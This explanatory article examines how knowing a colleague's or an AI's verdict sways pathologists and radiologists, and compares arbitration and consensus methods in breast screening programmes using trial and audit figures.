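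The calculation also suggests that unblinded reading produced about ten more unanimous diagnoses per 100 cases than blinded reading, and that about three of those ten were wrong. That is close to the error rate for all the final diagnoses, so the extra agreement was almost no guide to whether a diagnosis was correct.

Disagreement among the pathologists is a useful warning, because about half of the split decisions were wrong. At least one pathologist dissented from 81% of the wrong diagnoses with blinding, and from 70% without it. A laboratory that ordered further tests only when its pathologists disagreed would therefore have investigated fewer of its mistakes without blinding.

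Some of these mistakes would matter to patients. The expert panel classified one biopsy as a thicker invasive melanoma. Of the sixteen groups of unblinded pathologists who judged it, seven groups settled on class III or lower, which would mean the melanoma was not invasive. In two of those seven groups, all three pathologists agreed on class III.

The third pathologist was also more confident after agreeing with both earlier diagnoses, with confidence ratings averaging 0.56 points higher on a scale from 1 to 6 than when anyone disagreed. That is a fair difference, because nearly 90% of all ratings were 4, 5 or 6. Kerr and colleagues warn that unanimity could produce confidence in a wrong diagnosis.

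The confidence result doesn't prove that seeing the earlier diagnoses made anyone more confident. Pathologists agree more on easy cases and feel surer about them, so blinded pathologists would probably show the same pattern. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare the confidence of blinded and unblinded pathologists on the same slides.

### How the two results fit together

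The trial and Kerr's accuracy study probably used many of the same people. They had 149 and 151 unblinded participants, with matching proportions of men and similar experience, so a difference between the pathologists is unlikely to explain the different conclusions. The difference lies in the diagnoses they saw, which always conflicted with the participant's own in the trial but were whatever the earlier pathologists had said in the accuracy study.

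The percentages from Kerr and colleagues imply that two blinded pathologists would put the same case in different classes about 37% of the time. In the other 63% of cases, seeing the first diagnosis would usually just confirm what the second pathologist already thought. The trial's results therefore apply to the roughly one-third of cases where the two would otherwise disagree, and where following a colleague can correct a mistake as well as cause one.

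The simple copying model used earlier for radiologists closely fits Kerr's figures on agreement. If the second and third pathologists each copied the first diagnosis in 29% of cases and judged the rest alone, 60% of the groups would be unanimous and 4.7% would give three different answers. The observed figures were 59.8% and 4.6%, compared with 49.9% and 9.4% among blinded groups. The same model gives a copying rate of 57% for the Dutch radiologists.

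The model predicts accuracy less well. Copying without regard to who was right would have lowered the share of correct final diagnoses from 69.2% to about 67%, but the unblinded groups reached 69.9%. The pathologists in those groups may have adopted the earlier diagnosis more often when it was right. Their slightly greater experience or chance could also explain the difference.

If the pathologists were selective, they were making some use of the evidence in a colleague's opinion, but the three diagnoses should then not count as independent opinions.

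### The same test with an AI's answer

Two newer experiments tested whether an AI sways pathologists in the same way. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 images. The experts estimated alone first, then again two weeks later with the AI's estimate in view.

The experts' estimates improved overall. In about 7% of the assisted estimates, however, an expert who had been on the right side of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for one kind of genetic test, followed the AI to the wrong side. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the AI's figure had nearly as much weight as the expert's own earlier one, and it had more weight when the experts were short of time.

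These figures probably overstate the AI's influence. Rosbach and colleagues had no control group that made a second estimate without the AI, so the 7% includes people who would have changed their answers anyway. The AI's figure would also have partly predicted the final estimates even if every expert had ignored it, since both depend on how much tumour is in the image. Elmore's trial avoided the first problem by including cases with no earlier diagnosis.

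In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025), eight pathologists read 115 larynx biopsies with and without an AI's diagnosis, in random order. They found 88.8% of the invasive cancers with the AI, compared with 82.7% without it. They also agreed with one another more when they had the AI's diagnosis, with an average kappa of 0.74 compared with 0.62.

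Pathologists missed 35 cancers in 312 readings assisted by AI, and the AI was also wrong in 19 of those 35 cases. In five of the 19, the same pathologist had recognised the cancer when reading without the AI. Those five are few compared with the overall gain, since at their unassisted miss rate the pathologists would have missed about 54 cancers. But all 19 shared errors were on six slides, and the second opinion gave those patients little protection against an error in the first.

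### A quick look before or after the full reading

Cervical screening offers another comparison, because laboratories can check a smear quickly either before or after the full reading. Laboratory staff search each smear for abnormal cells, and most smears are normal. In rapid review, someone takes a brief second look at every smear that the full reading has classed as negative or inadequate. Only those smears are reviewed, so the reviewer knows the first verdict. *Technological advances*, a review of the Welsh programme, describes a recommended check of 60 seconds per smear.

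Rapid prescreening is blinded by design, because the brief look comes before the full reading and there is no earlier result to see. Tavares, Alves de Sousa and colleagues (2011), in *Improvement in the routine screening of cervical smears*, applied both rapid prescreening and rapid review to 12,208 smears. Of the 244 abnormal smears that the full reading missed, prescreening had flagged 220 (90%) and rapid review found 140 (57%).

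In a similar study of 9,318 smears, Tobias, Vitalino and colleagues (2018) found a smaller gap, 66% against 58%. In *Metaanalysis of the accuracy of rapid prescreening relative to full screening*, Schenck, Ellison and Hanselaar (2003) pooled six earlier studies and estimated that prescreening alone detected 2.8% of all abnormal smears, about as many as rapid review adds. The advantage of looking first is therefore not consistent across studies.

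The 90% figure is also too high to take literally. In the same study, prescreening flagged only 76% of all the abnormal smears, so it seems to have done better on those the full reading missed, which should have been harder. The likely reason is that Tavares and colleagues re-examined a smear in detail only when the results conflicted, so they never counted abnormalities that the full reading and both quick checks missed. This inflates the detection rates of both quick checks.

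Even a reliable gap between prescreening and rapid review would not isolate the effect of knowing the first reader's verdict. Based on the published rates, about 7% of smears in prescreening were abnormal, compared with about 2% in rapid review, because the full reading had already removed most of the abnormal ones. People searching for something rare may become less watchful whether or not they trust the first reader. At least two Welsh laboratories mixed known abnormal smears into the review pile to check that reviewers were still finding them.

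### Should the consultant receive the first report?

In Kerr's survey, 85% of the 151 dermatopathologists said they preferred to receive the first diagnosis when giving a second opinion. A pathology report also helps staff identify the patient and match the specimens, which is partly why Mayo Clinic Laboratories' *Pathology Consultation* requires one with every request.

Ruifeng Guo, a pathologist at the Mayo Clinic, told The Hospitalist that there is also a medical reason to read the first report, since it sometimes includes critical information. Guo said the decision to read it should depend on the case. Kerr's study did not test the value of such information, because its participants knew only the patient's age and sex, the biopsy site and the specimen type.

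Clinical facts can change what pathologists conclude. In *The Influence of Clinical Information in the Histopathologic Diagnosis*, a panel judged 99 moles and melanomas, first from the tissue alone and then with clinical information. The panellists all agreed on 36 cases in the first reading and 51 in the second. More agreement does not necessarily mean more accuracy, as Kerr's results show. But the clinical information came from outside the slide, whereas a colleague's diagnosis is largely another reading of the same slide.

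Supporters of blinding reply that a laboratory can share the facts of a case while withholding the first diagnosis. The Royal College of Pathologists describes double reporting as two or more pathologists jointly reporting a case with all the slides and the relevant clinical information, and a consultant could have all of that without the first diagnosis. A clerk could still use the full report to check the patient's identity.

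Facts can also shift a reading in unhelpful ways, as studies of cervical smears show. Human papillomavirus (HPV) causes most cervical cancer, so a positive HPV test is a good reason to look carefully. In Ramírez and Almonte's *Impact of knowledge of human papillomavirus positivity on cervical cytology performance*, Latin American laboratories reread smears from HPV-positive women, knowing the HPV result but not the earlier reading. Sensitivity for severe precancerous changes and cancer rose from 47.2% to 58.9%, while specificity fell from 89.4% to 78.9%. The readers seem to have become more willing to call a smear abnormal but little better at telling diseased women from healthy ones.

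In *Knowledge of the HPV status biases cytotechnologists' interpretation of Pap tests* (2017), eight laboratory specialists read 250 smears twice, once with the HPV result and once without it. Knowing that the result was positive made them more likely to call a previously negative smear abnormal, but they did not detect more disease. If both readers know the same fact and overreact to it, hiding the first diagnosis from the second reader will not prevent the shared error.

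Withholding the first diagnosis removes a social pressure that clinical facts do not create. Elmore told The Medical Republic that clinicians admit they want to support the first pathologist and avoid upsetting them. Nima Mesbah Ardakani, a dermatopathologist in Perth, agreed that respect for a colleague can influence a second opinion. He and his colleagues look at the first diagnosis only after making their own. They still want to see it because a difference that affects treatment has to be explained clearly.

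The two sides of the argument over withholding the first report disagree less than it seems. Elmore wants consultants to examine the slides without the report "at least initially", and 77% of the dermatopathologists in Kerr's survey said they already look at the slides before reading the first diagnosis. But they read it before finalising their own, and only 11% wait until afterwards. Unless consultants record a diagnosis before opening the report, nobody can tell whether the report changed their mind. Kerr and colleagues propose a blinded review first, then a discussion between the two pathologists if they disagree.

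## How are disagreements between two readers settled, and what does each method lose?

Programmes that review the cases their readers disagree on miss some cancers in women whom one reader wanted to recall. Recalling every woman whom either reader flags avoids that loss but recalls many more healthy women. In a Dutch simulation of blinded reading, a third radiologist would have cut the recall rate from 3.4% to 2.2% and sensitivity from 83.2% to 76.0%. Unblinded reading without a third radiologist had the same 76.0% sensitivity but recalled 2.8% of women. If a programme needs to limit recalls, blinding its readers and reviewing their disagreements therefore looks better than showing the second reader the first reader's verdict.

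### Who makes the final decision

| Procedure for a discordant reading | Where | What it takes to recall the woman |
|---|---|---|
| No review | Southern Netherlands, 2009–2011 | One reader's vote |
| Third reader | 13 English centres | The third reader's decision |
| Discussion between the two readers | Norway | Their agreement, or a third radiologist's decision if they can't agree |
| Discussion, then a panel of three | Netherlands, 1998–2001 | One panel member's vote, if the discussion fails |
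| Panel of three to five | Ireland | One member's vote after discussion |
| Reassessment by one of the two readers | Netherlands today | That reader's decision, or a third radiologist's |

The English figure comes from the trial that Cooper and colleagues analysed. Of its 46 centres, 13 used a third reader and 33 used a group of two or more.

Under the current Dutch procedure, as Gommers describes it, neither of the two original radiologists can dismiss a case alone. Norway has a similar rule for stronger suspicions. If a radiologist scored the mammogram 3 or higher on the five-point scale, the meeting can't dismiss the case unless that radiologist agrees.

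The names of these procedures don't reliably indicate how they work. Hackney, Szczepura and colleagues (2017), in *Review of the evidence on the use of arbitration or consensus*, examined 26 studies and found that researchers used "arbitration" and "consensus" interchangeably, and sometimes together, as in "consensus-based arbitration". In some of the studies, "consensus" means recalling a woman only if both readers want to, so either reader can veto a recall.

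The arbitration procedure can also affect the initial readings. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) used past readings from two London centres. One centre arbitrated only disagreements, and the other arbitrated every proposed recall, even when both readers agreed. Readers at the second centre flagged a much larger share of healthy women. If a flag from either reader counts as a recall, specificity before arbitration was 88.8% there and 93.6% at the first centre. After arbitration, the two centres had nearly the same specificity (96.6% and 96.4%) and sensitivity. Readers at the second centre may have flagged doubtful cases more freely because they knew a colleague would review them.

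### What the arbitrator already knows

Arbitrators usually see both earlier verdicts, so their own is not an independent judgement. They saw both in three of the British studies that Hackney and colleagues reviewed. In the study by Warren and colleagues, the first two readers' decisions were on the paperwork, as they would be in normal practice.

Seeing the earlier verdicts matters less for an arbitrator than for a second reader, because when the first two readers disagree about recall, the arbitrator has no majority to follow. The arbitrator might still side with the more senior colleague if the names are visible. Even with the verdicts hidden, the arbitrator would not be fully independent, since a case only reaches arbitration if the first two readers disagreed or both wanted a recall.

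Knowing the verdicts also changes the arbitrator's task. In one of the British studies, the third reader only had to decide what to do about a lesion already pointed out. An arbitrator in that position is unlikely to overlook the lesion, but can still misjudge it and has less reason to search the rest of the image.

Arbitrators also know that most of the cases they see are harmless. In the Coventry audit by Garnett, 5,635 arbitrations led to 1,519 recalls and 128 cancers, so the programme found cancer in about 2% of the arbitrated cases. If few of the women not recalled had cancer, an arbitrator who dismissed every case would have been right nearly 98% of the time. That could make it easy to dismiss a faint cancer, though none of the 26 studies compared arbitrators who saw the earlier verdicts with arbitrators who did not.

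### A simulated third reader in the Netherlands

The best evidence on what arbitration loses comes from the Dutch region that alternated between blinded and unblinded reading. The region had recalled every woman whom either radiologist flagged, so researchers knew from hospital records which of them had cancer. They then gave each case on which the two radiologists had disagreed to a randomly chosen third, who decided, without knowing the outcome, whether the woman should be recalled.

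Discordant cases made up 57.2% of recalls after blinded reading and 29.1% after unblinded reading. Hackney and colleagues summarise the results for all 84,927 screens:

| | Blinded, every disagreement recalled | Blinded, third reader decides | Unblinded, every disagreement recalled | Unblinded, third reader decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 3.4% | 2.2% | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| Sensitivity | 83.2% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 72.7% |
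| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 7.5 | 6.8 | 6.6 | 6.3 |
| Positive predictive value | 22.3% | 31.2% | 23.2% | 27.5% |

The two middle columns have the same sensitivity, but blinded reading with a third reader recalled about six fewer women per 1,000. The match in sensitivity is partly luck, because each figure is based on fewer than 400 cancers and the true difference could be about six percentage points in either direction. The difference in recall rates is much too large to be due to chance.

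The fall in the detection rate after blinded reading, from 7.5 to 6.8 per 1,000, was not statistically significant, but it still counts as a loss, because a third reader who can only cancel recalls can't find extra cancers to make up for the ones dismissed. The published rates imply that the third radiologists would have dismissed about 500 women after blinded reading, about 28 of them with cancer, and about 230 after unblinded reading, 12 of them with cancer. Either way, roughly one dismissed woman in 19 had cancer. The dismissed cancers were no more likely than the others to be small or to be DCIS.

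Real arbitration might work differently. The third radiologists' decisions had no effect on any woman's care, so they may have dismissed cases more or less readily than they would have in practice. The first two radiologists had worked under a rule that every suspicion led to a recall. If they had expected a review, they might have flagged more cases, as the readers at the second London centre seem to have done.

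The simulation also counted every dismissed cancer as an interval cancer. In practice, some would have gone undetected until the next screen, and the usual calculation of sensitivity does not count those as missed. A programme that introduced arbitration would therefore probably record a fall in sensitivity of less than seven points, even if it dismissed just as many cancers.

### Why a third reader discards what blinding adds

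When a blinded second reader spots a cancer that the first reader passed as normal, only one of them favours recall. Under arbitration, the programme keeps each cancer it gains from blinding in this way only if a third reader also favours recall. The third reader may well miss it too, since cancers that one trained reader has already passed are harder to recognise than average.

In the earlier example with 60 plain cancers and 20 faint ones, each reader misses 10% of the plain cancers and 70% of the faint ones. Two blinded readers would disagree on about 11 plain cancers and eight faint ones. A third reader of the same ability would recall about ten of the 11 plain cancers, but only two or three of the eight faint ones. Arbitration would lose about seven cancers, six of them faint. Real arbitrators should do somewhat better if they are told where to look.

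In the Dutch simulation, arbitration after blinded reading lowered sensitivity by 7.2 points, as much as blinding had added. The cancers dismissed at arbitration may not have been the same ones that blinding had helped to find.

Programmes can miss fewer cancers by arbitrating only disagreements over low-suspicion findings. Klompenhouwer and colleagues simulated a third reader who decided a case only when the radiologist who wanted a recall had chosen BI-RADS 0, the low-suspicion category. If that radiologist had chosen category 4 or 5, the woman would be recalled without a third reading.

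| | Recall rate | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Blinded, every disagreement recalled | 3.4% | 83.2% |
| Blinded, third reader decides BI-RADS 0 disagreements | 2.8% | 81.2% |
| Blinded, third reader decides every disagreement | 2.2% | 76.0% |
| Unblinded, every disagreement recalled | 2.8% | 76.0% |

After blinded reading, this limited arbitration achieved half the reduction in recalls with less than a third of the loss in sensitivity. Its recall rate was the same as that of unblinded reading without arbitration, and its sensitivity was about five percentage points higher, although that difference could be due to chance.

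Across the blinded and unblinded screens, the third radiologist dismissed about 40 cancers when deciding every disagreement, but would have dismissed 13 if arbitration had been limited to BI-RADS 0 disagreements. In most of the 40, the third radiologist overruled a radiologist who had thought the finding suspicious or highly suggestive of cancer. Klompenhouwer and colleagues recommend arbitration for the BI-RADS 0 disagreements.

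### Cancers dismissed at consensus in Norway

Norway's national breast screening programme settles disagreements by consensus. *Screening-detected breast cancers* (Hofvind, Geller and colleagues, 2009) analysed just over a million of its screens, each scored separately by two radiologists. For 1,326 of the 5,611 cancers the programme detected (23.6%), one radiologist had flagged the screen and the other had scored it as normal.

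The consensus meetings dismissed 40,312 cases, which included about two thirds of the disagreements and 18% of the cases that both radiologists had flagged. Doctors later diagnosed 117 interval cancers among these women, or 2.9 per 1,000, compared with 1.7 per 1,000 among women whom both radiologists had passed. But those 117 made up only 6.5% of all interval cancers in the programme.

In *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022) repeated the analysis for 487,118 women with digital mammograms. Women whose readers disagreed accounted for 23.0% of the detected cancers, nearly the same share as before. By coincidence, 117 interval cancers again followed a dismissal, but they made up 12.8% of all interval cancers. After adjustment for age and for whether it was the woman's first screen, the odds of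 an interval cancer were 2.4 times as high after a dismissal as after two normal readings.

The meetings dismissed 27,008 women after a disagreement, and 340 of them were diagnosed with breast cancer within about two years. Of these, 97 had interval cancers, and the next screen found the other 243. A programme that tracked only interval cancers would not have counted most of these cancers.

Some of the 340 cancers did not result from a mistake by the meeting. The tumour may have appeared after the screen, or somewhere other than the spot that had worried the radiologist. Martiniussen and colleagues cite a Norwegian review of women who had an interval cancer after a false alarm. Only 43% of these women had originally been recalled for the finding that later proved to be cancer.

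The delay probably mattered more for some women than for others. Interval cancers after a dismissal had a median diameter of 20 mm, and 42% had spread to lymph nodes, much like the interval cancers that followed two normal readings. Cancers found in dismissed women at the next screen had a median diameter of 14 mm, and 20% had spread to lymph nodes. They did not differ significantly from cancers found at that screen in women whose earlier readings were both normal.

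If the programme had also recalled the 27,008 dismissed women, its recall rate would have risen from 4.1% to 9.6%, and it would have found at most one extra cancer per 79 extra recalls. Among the women recalled at the meetings after a disagreement, about one in 13 had cancer, so the meetings clearly separated the two groups well. Martiniussen and colleagues suggest offering the dismissed women another screen after one year, which might catch some of their cancers earlier without recalling everyone at once, but could also lead to more false alarms.

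### Comparing losses between programmes

Other programmes have also counted the cancers later found among women they did not recall. Duijm, Groenewoud and colleagues (2004), in *Independent Double Reading of Screening Mammograms in the Netherlands*, followed 65,779 Dutch women. The two radiologists reading each woman's mammograms disagreed about 332 women, and still disagreed about 183 after discussion. A panel of three recalled 89 of those 183, of whom 20 had cancer. The next screen found three cancers at the disputed site among the 94 women the panel did not recall.

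Shaw, Flanagan and colleagues (2007), in *Arbitration and Consensus in a National Breast Screening Program*, reported on 128,569 Irish screens. Panels discussed 1,351 cases and recalled 617, which led to 72 cancer diagnoses. Nine of the 734 women not recalled were later diagnosed with cancer. Recalling all 1,351 would have raised the recall rate from 4.4% to 5.0%, but the detection rate only from 7.46 to 7.53 per 1,000.

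*Consensus approach to discrepancies arising from independent double reading of screening mammograms* (Hiscock and Hurst, 2008) reports that the consensus process in Norwich recalled 1,942 women, 161 of whom had cancer. The process missed three cancers among the 2,264 women it dismissed over six years.

| | Women dismissed | Cancers among them | Women dismissed per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch simulation, blinded | about 500 | about 28 | 18 |
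| Dutch panel, 1998–2001 | 94 | 3 | 31 |
| Norway, 2006–2017, disagreements only | 27,008 | 340 | 79 |
| Ireland, 2000–2005 | 734 | 9 | 82 |
| Norwich | 2,264 | 3 | 755 |

The last column can't be used to rank the methods, because much of its spread, from 18 to 755, comes from how thoroughly the researchers could look for cancer. In the Dutch simulation, every woman had in fact been to hospital for tests. In the other programmes, the dismissed women went home without tests, so researchers could count only the cancers that were found later. The Norwich audit used the narrowest definition, counting only cancers diagnosed between screens at the site the readers had discussed. Norway counted any breast cancer found up to and including the next screen.

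The programmes also reviewed different kinds of cases. Norwegian radiologists flag slight doubts, so at their meetings they dismiss many women who were unlikely to have cancer. Dutch radiologists recall few women, so a suspicion from one of them is more likely to indicate cancer.

The London data show part of the loss from arbitration that ordinary records do not. Warren and colleagues had new pairs of readers repeat the arbitration and compared their decisions with what happened to the women over more than three years. At least one of the original two readers had flagged 21 of the 136 women who later had an interval cancer, and the new arbitrators dismissed 13 of them. Readers had also flagged 30 of the 235 women whose cancer appeared at the next screen, and the arbitrators dismissed 17. The cancer was not necessarily at the spot the reader had flagged, so these figures are upper limits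 on how many cancers the readers had seen.

The new arbitrators also dismissed 26 of the 352 women whom the centres had originally recalled and found to have cancer. Whether a woman with a doubtful mammogram has further tests can therefore depend on who arbitrates.

In exchange for these losses, arbitration raised specificity from 91.3% to 96.5%, or about 52 fewer false alarms per 1,000 healthy women.

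### One arbitrator or a panel?

Some British centres prefer panels because they think a group will miss fewer cancers and because discussing difficult cases is good training. Hackney and colleagues found no evidence that panels miss fewer cancers, and no study that directly compared a panel's accuracy with a single arbitrator's.

The voting rule may matter more than the number of arbitrators. Suppose that each arbitrator, deciding independently, would dismiss a particular cancer half the time. A majority vote of three would then dismiss it as often as a single arbitrator would. A panel of three that recalled the woman on any one member's vote would dismiss it one time in eight. That rule would also recall more women who don't have cancer, and the panel's advantage would shrink if its members found the same cases difficult.

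Discussion can weaken the protection of a one-vote rule. The Dutch panel members in the 2004 study knew that the first two radiologists had disagreed, but did not see one another's decisions. An Irish panel, which usually included one or both of the original readers, talked before voting, so a lone member who suspected cancer could be talked out of it. Hackney and colleagues describe how a dominant member can sway a panel, and how people may say what they believe the others want to hear. In a Finnish study in their review, readers did not discuss cases, so that none could overrule another.

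The Irish panels have still produced fairly steady results. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does double reading mammography make sense?* reports that panels at a Dublin centre recalled 40% of the women they discussed between 2010 and 2014, and that those women accounted for 108 cancers, or 9.4% of all the cancers diagnosed. Records of interval cancers were poor, so the study provides little evidence of what the panels missed.

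### Disagreements that never reach an arbitrator

Arbitration cannot correct mistakes that both readers make, and anchoring makes these shared mistakes more common. In the Dutch region, fewer than half as many cases would have gone to a third reader with unblinded reading as with blinded reading.

Norway's meetings also review cases that both radiologists flagged, to guard against mistaken joint recalls. In the data from Hofvind and colleagues, the meetings dismissed 3,932 of these 21,928 cases. Norwegian radiologists read blinded, so both had flagged these cases independently. Unblinded readers would probably produce more joint recalls worth reviewing.

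Nobody reviews the cases that both readers call normal, and most interval cancers come from this group even when the readers are blinded. In the newer Norwegian data, 735 of the 911 interval cancers (81%) followed two normal readings. Many of those tumours were probably invisible or absent at the time, but some were visible, and an arbitrator had no chance to find them.

Anchoring can therefore make arbitration look safer than it is. When Duijm and colleagues studied unblinded Dutch reading between 2003 and 2006, the two radiologists discussed their disagreements and dismissed only 25 women in 106,093 screens. One of the 25 later had an interval cancer. Recalling all of them would have raised sensitivity only from 68.6% to 68.8%, so settling disagreements by discussion seemed to lose almost no sensitivity. But the second radiologist could see the first's verdict, which may have prevented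 some disagreements from arising.

The simulated third reader shows the same pattern. Arbitration lowered sensitivity by 3.3 points after unblinded reading and by 7.2 points after blinded reading, probably because the unblinded second readers had already passed as normal some of the cancers that a blinded reader would have disputed. Unblinded reading with a third reader had the lowest sensitivity of the four combinations, at 72.7%.

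## What happens when one of the two readers is an AI?

An AI can replace one of two radiologists without reducing the number of cancers a programme finds, even if the AI and the remaining radiologist don't see each other's verdicts. But at consensus or arbitration, radiologists dismiss most of the cases that only the AI flagged, including some cancers, so much of what the AI could add is lost. Radiologists who see the AI's marks while reading are more accurate when the AI is right and less accurate when it is wrong.

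### ScreenTrustCAD, a trial with three blinded readings

The closest thing to blinded double reading with an AI is ScreenTrustCAD, a trial at a Stockholm hospital that Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023) describe in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*. Two radiologists and an AI each judged the mammograms of 55,581 women without seeing one another's results. If any of the three flagged a woman, two radiologists who could see the AI's score and marks discussed her case and decided whether to recall her.

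Because nearly every woman had all three readings, the researchers could compare different combinations of readers on the same mammograms:

| | Two radiologists | One radiologist and AI | AI alone | Two radiologists and AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women flagged | 4,104 | 4,972 | 3,162 | 6,002 |
| Women recalled after consensus | 1,629 | 1,556 | 861 | 1,716 |
| Cancers found | 250 | 261 | 246 | 269 |

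One radiologist and the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with a margin of error from no difference to 9% more. The radiologist and the AI also flagged 21% more women, but consensus removed so many of these that the programme would have recalled slightly fewer women than with two radiologists. The AI alone found nearly as many cancers as two radiologists, with about half the recalls.

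These counts cover only cancers that someone flagged and the consensus discussion let through. The trial therefore could not measure sensitivity.

An AI could be a good second reader because it misses fewer cancers than a radiologist or because it misses different ones. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026), a German study, allows a rough check. It added an AI to the usual two radiologists for 15,356 women, and the three readers together found 115 cancers. The average radiologist missed about 27 of these and the AI missed 13. Both radiologists missed the same 10 cancers, while the AI and one radiologist would both have missed four or five.

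If the readers' misses had been unrelated, those last two figures would have been about six and three. Both pairs therefore shared somewhat more misses than expected by chance, to a similar degree. The AI seems to have been the better partner mostly because it missed fewer cancers. The true overlap must be larger for both pairs, because the study could not count cancers that all three readers missed.

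The AI missed different types of cancer than the radiologists did, though. It flagged 13 of the 14 purely lobular cancers, which start in the milk-producing glands, while the average radiologist flagged seven. But it missed four of the 12 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, while the average radiologist missed one or two. All nine invasive cancers that only the AI found were of a slow-growing subtype, so the concern about overdiagnosis applies to AI readers too.

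### When only the AI flags a case

In Stockholm, the AI alone flagged 1,898 women. At consensus, the radiologists recalled 87 of them, of whom 19 had cancer. The AI had marked the right spot in all 19. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* breaks down the consensus decisions by who had flagged the woman. The last column below is the product of the other two.

| Who flagged the woman | Recalled at consensus | Cancer among those recalled | Cancers found per 100 flagged |
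|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% | 0.5 |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 57.2% | 2.5% | 1.4 |
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% | 1.0 |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% | 9.7 |
| All three | 82.6% | 34.2% | 28.2 |

Women flagged by both radiologists but not the AI were more than 12 times as likely to be recalled as women flagged only by the AI, yet the two groups had similar numbers of detected cancers per 100 women. From the table, the AI's verdict also appears to have been more informative than a second radiologist's. The yield was 0.5 cancers per 100 women flagged by one radiologist alone, 1.4 per 100 flagged by both radiologists, and 9.7 per 100 flagged by one radiologist and the AI.

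Dembrower and colleagues think the radiologists at consensus were "nudged towards a negative decision" because they knew that two colleagues had seen nothing suspicious. If so, they were anchoring on the human verdicts, and the trial probably understates what the AI could contribute, because a programme that replaced one radiologist with AI would have only one normal human verdict to weigh against the AI's flag.

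The high cancer rate among the recalled women does not prove that consensus was too strict. If most of the AI's false alarms were easy to recognise, the radiologists could have dismissed nearly all of them and still recalled most of the women with cancer. The German study gives some support to this more favourable interpretation, as does GEMINI, in which experienced readers reviewed additional cases that an AI had flagged (*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*).

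| | Extra cases flagged by the AI | Recalled | Cancers found | Cancers per 100 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm | 1,898 | 87 (4.6%) | 19 | 1.0 |
| Germany | 861 | 149 (17.3%) | 10 | 1.2 |
| GEMINI | 1,345 | 55 (4.1%) | 11 | 0.8 |

The German radiologists recalled nearly four times as large a share of these women as the Swedish radiologists did, but found only slightly more cancers per flag. The comparison is loose because the studies used different populations and AI settings, and the numbers of cancers are small. In GEMINI, the readers dismissed more than half of the extra cases after looking at the women's earlier mammograms, which the AI had not used. Earlier mammograms help because a suspicious spot that has looked the same for years is less worrying than a new one.

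Only follow-up can show how many of the dismissed women had cancer. When AuntMinnie reported on the Stockholm decisions, the researchers were still waiting to count the interval cancers.

### Arbitration with an AI second reader in London

In the London study described earlier, Warren and colleagues also replaced the second human reader with an AI made by Google and repeated the arbitration. The arbitrators saw the first reader's opinion alongside the AI's verdict and marks.

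The next table shows the share of women with cancer who were flagged before arbitration and recalled after it. The original screening had found the first group of cancers, so the human readers had necessarily flagged all of them.

| When the cancer came to light | Two humans, before | Two humans, after | Human and AI, before | Human and AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the original screen | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
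| Before the next screen | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| At the next screen | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |

Before arbitration, the human and AI pair flagged about a third of the 371 women whose cancers were found later, more than twice as many as the two humans flagged. Arbitration removed most of this advantage. After it, the process with the AI recalled 31 of these women and the process with two humans recalled 21. Arbitrators dismissed about 75% of the later cancers flagged by the human and AI pair, compared with 59% of those flagged by two humans.

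The overall detection rate after arbitration was 7.8 per 1,000 with the AI and 7.6 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. A companion study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, stopped before arbitration and found a much larger gain, from about 8.6 to 10.2 per 1,000 with an AI second reader. Studies that leave out the final human decision can therefore make an AI reader look more useful than it would be in practice.

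In total, the arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer or later developed it, and on 2,307 of the 3,124 healthy women it had flagged. About one in 26 of the women whose AI flags they overruled therefore had cancer or later developed it.

Not all 93 cases were failures to recognise good advice. Researchers knew the location of the cancer in 84 of these women, and the AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of those 84. An arbitrator who found nothing at the marked spot was right about that spot. In another 20 women, the AI had marked the cancer but also other places, which may have made the correct mark less convincing. Three quarters of the 93 women had earlier mammograms available, and the arbitrators often said these had changed their decision.

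An AI reader also shifts work from reading to arbitration. The AI arm needed 46% fewer human readings but 53% more arbitrations. At the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, arbitrations more than doubled. Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time would still fall by 36% to 44% if an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading.

### MASAI and reading with the AI in view

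The other way to use an AI is to show its marks to the radiologists while they read. The largest test is MASAI, a randomised trial of about 106,000 Swedish women whose final results Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The control group had standard double reading without AI. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* gives these figures:

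| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers larger than 2 cm or more advanced | 38 | 48 |

The gain of nearly seven points in sensitivity is about as large as the gain from blinding in the Dutch region. Interval cancers overall were 12% less common with the AI, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, though this difference could be due to chance. The AI also reduced the number of human readings by 44%.

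MASAI is strong evidence for the combined procedure, but it cannot isolate the effect of seeing the AI's marks. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read the mammograms with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores. The radiologists could also see the AI's marks. According to Gommers's thesis, only experienced radiologists did the single readings.

Any of these changes could have raised sensitivity. For example, radiologists may search more carefully when they know a mammogram belongs to the high-risk group, even if they see no marks on it. To measure the effect of the marks, a trial would need two groups with the same risk scores and reading lists but with the marks hidden in one. MASAI does show that any harm from following wrong marks was smaller than the benefit of everything else.

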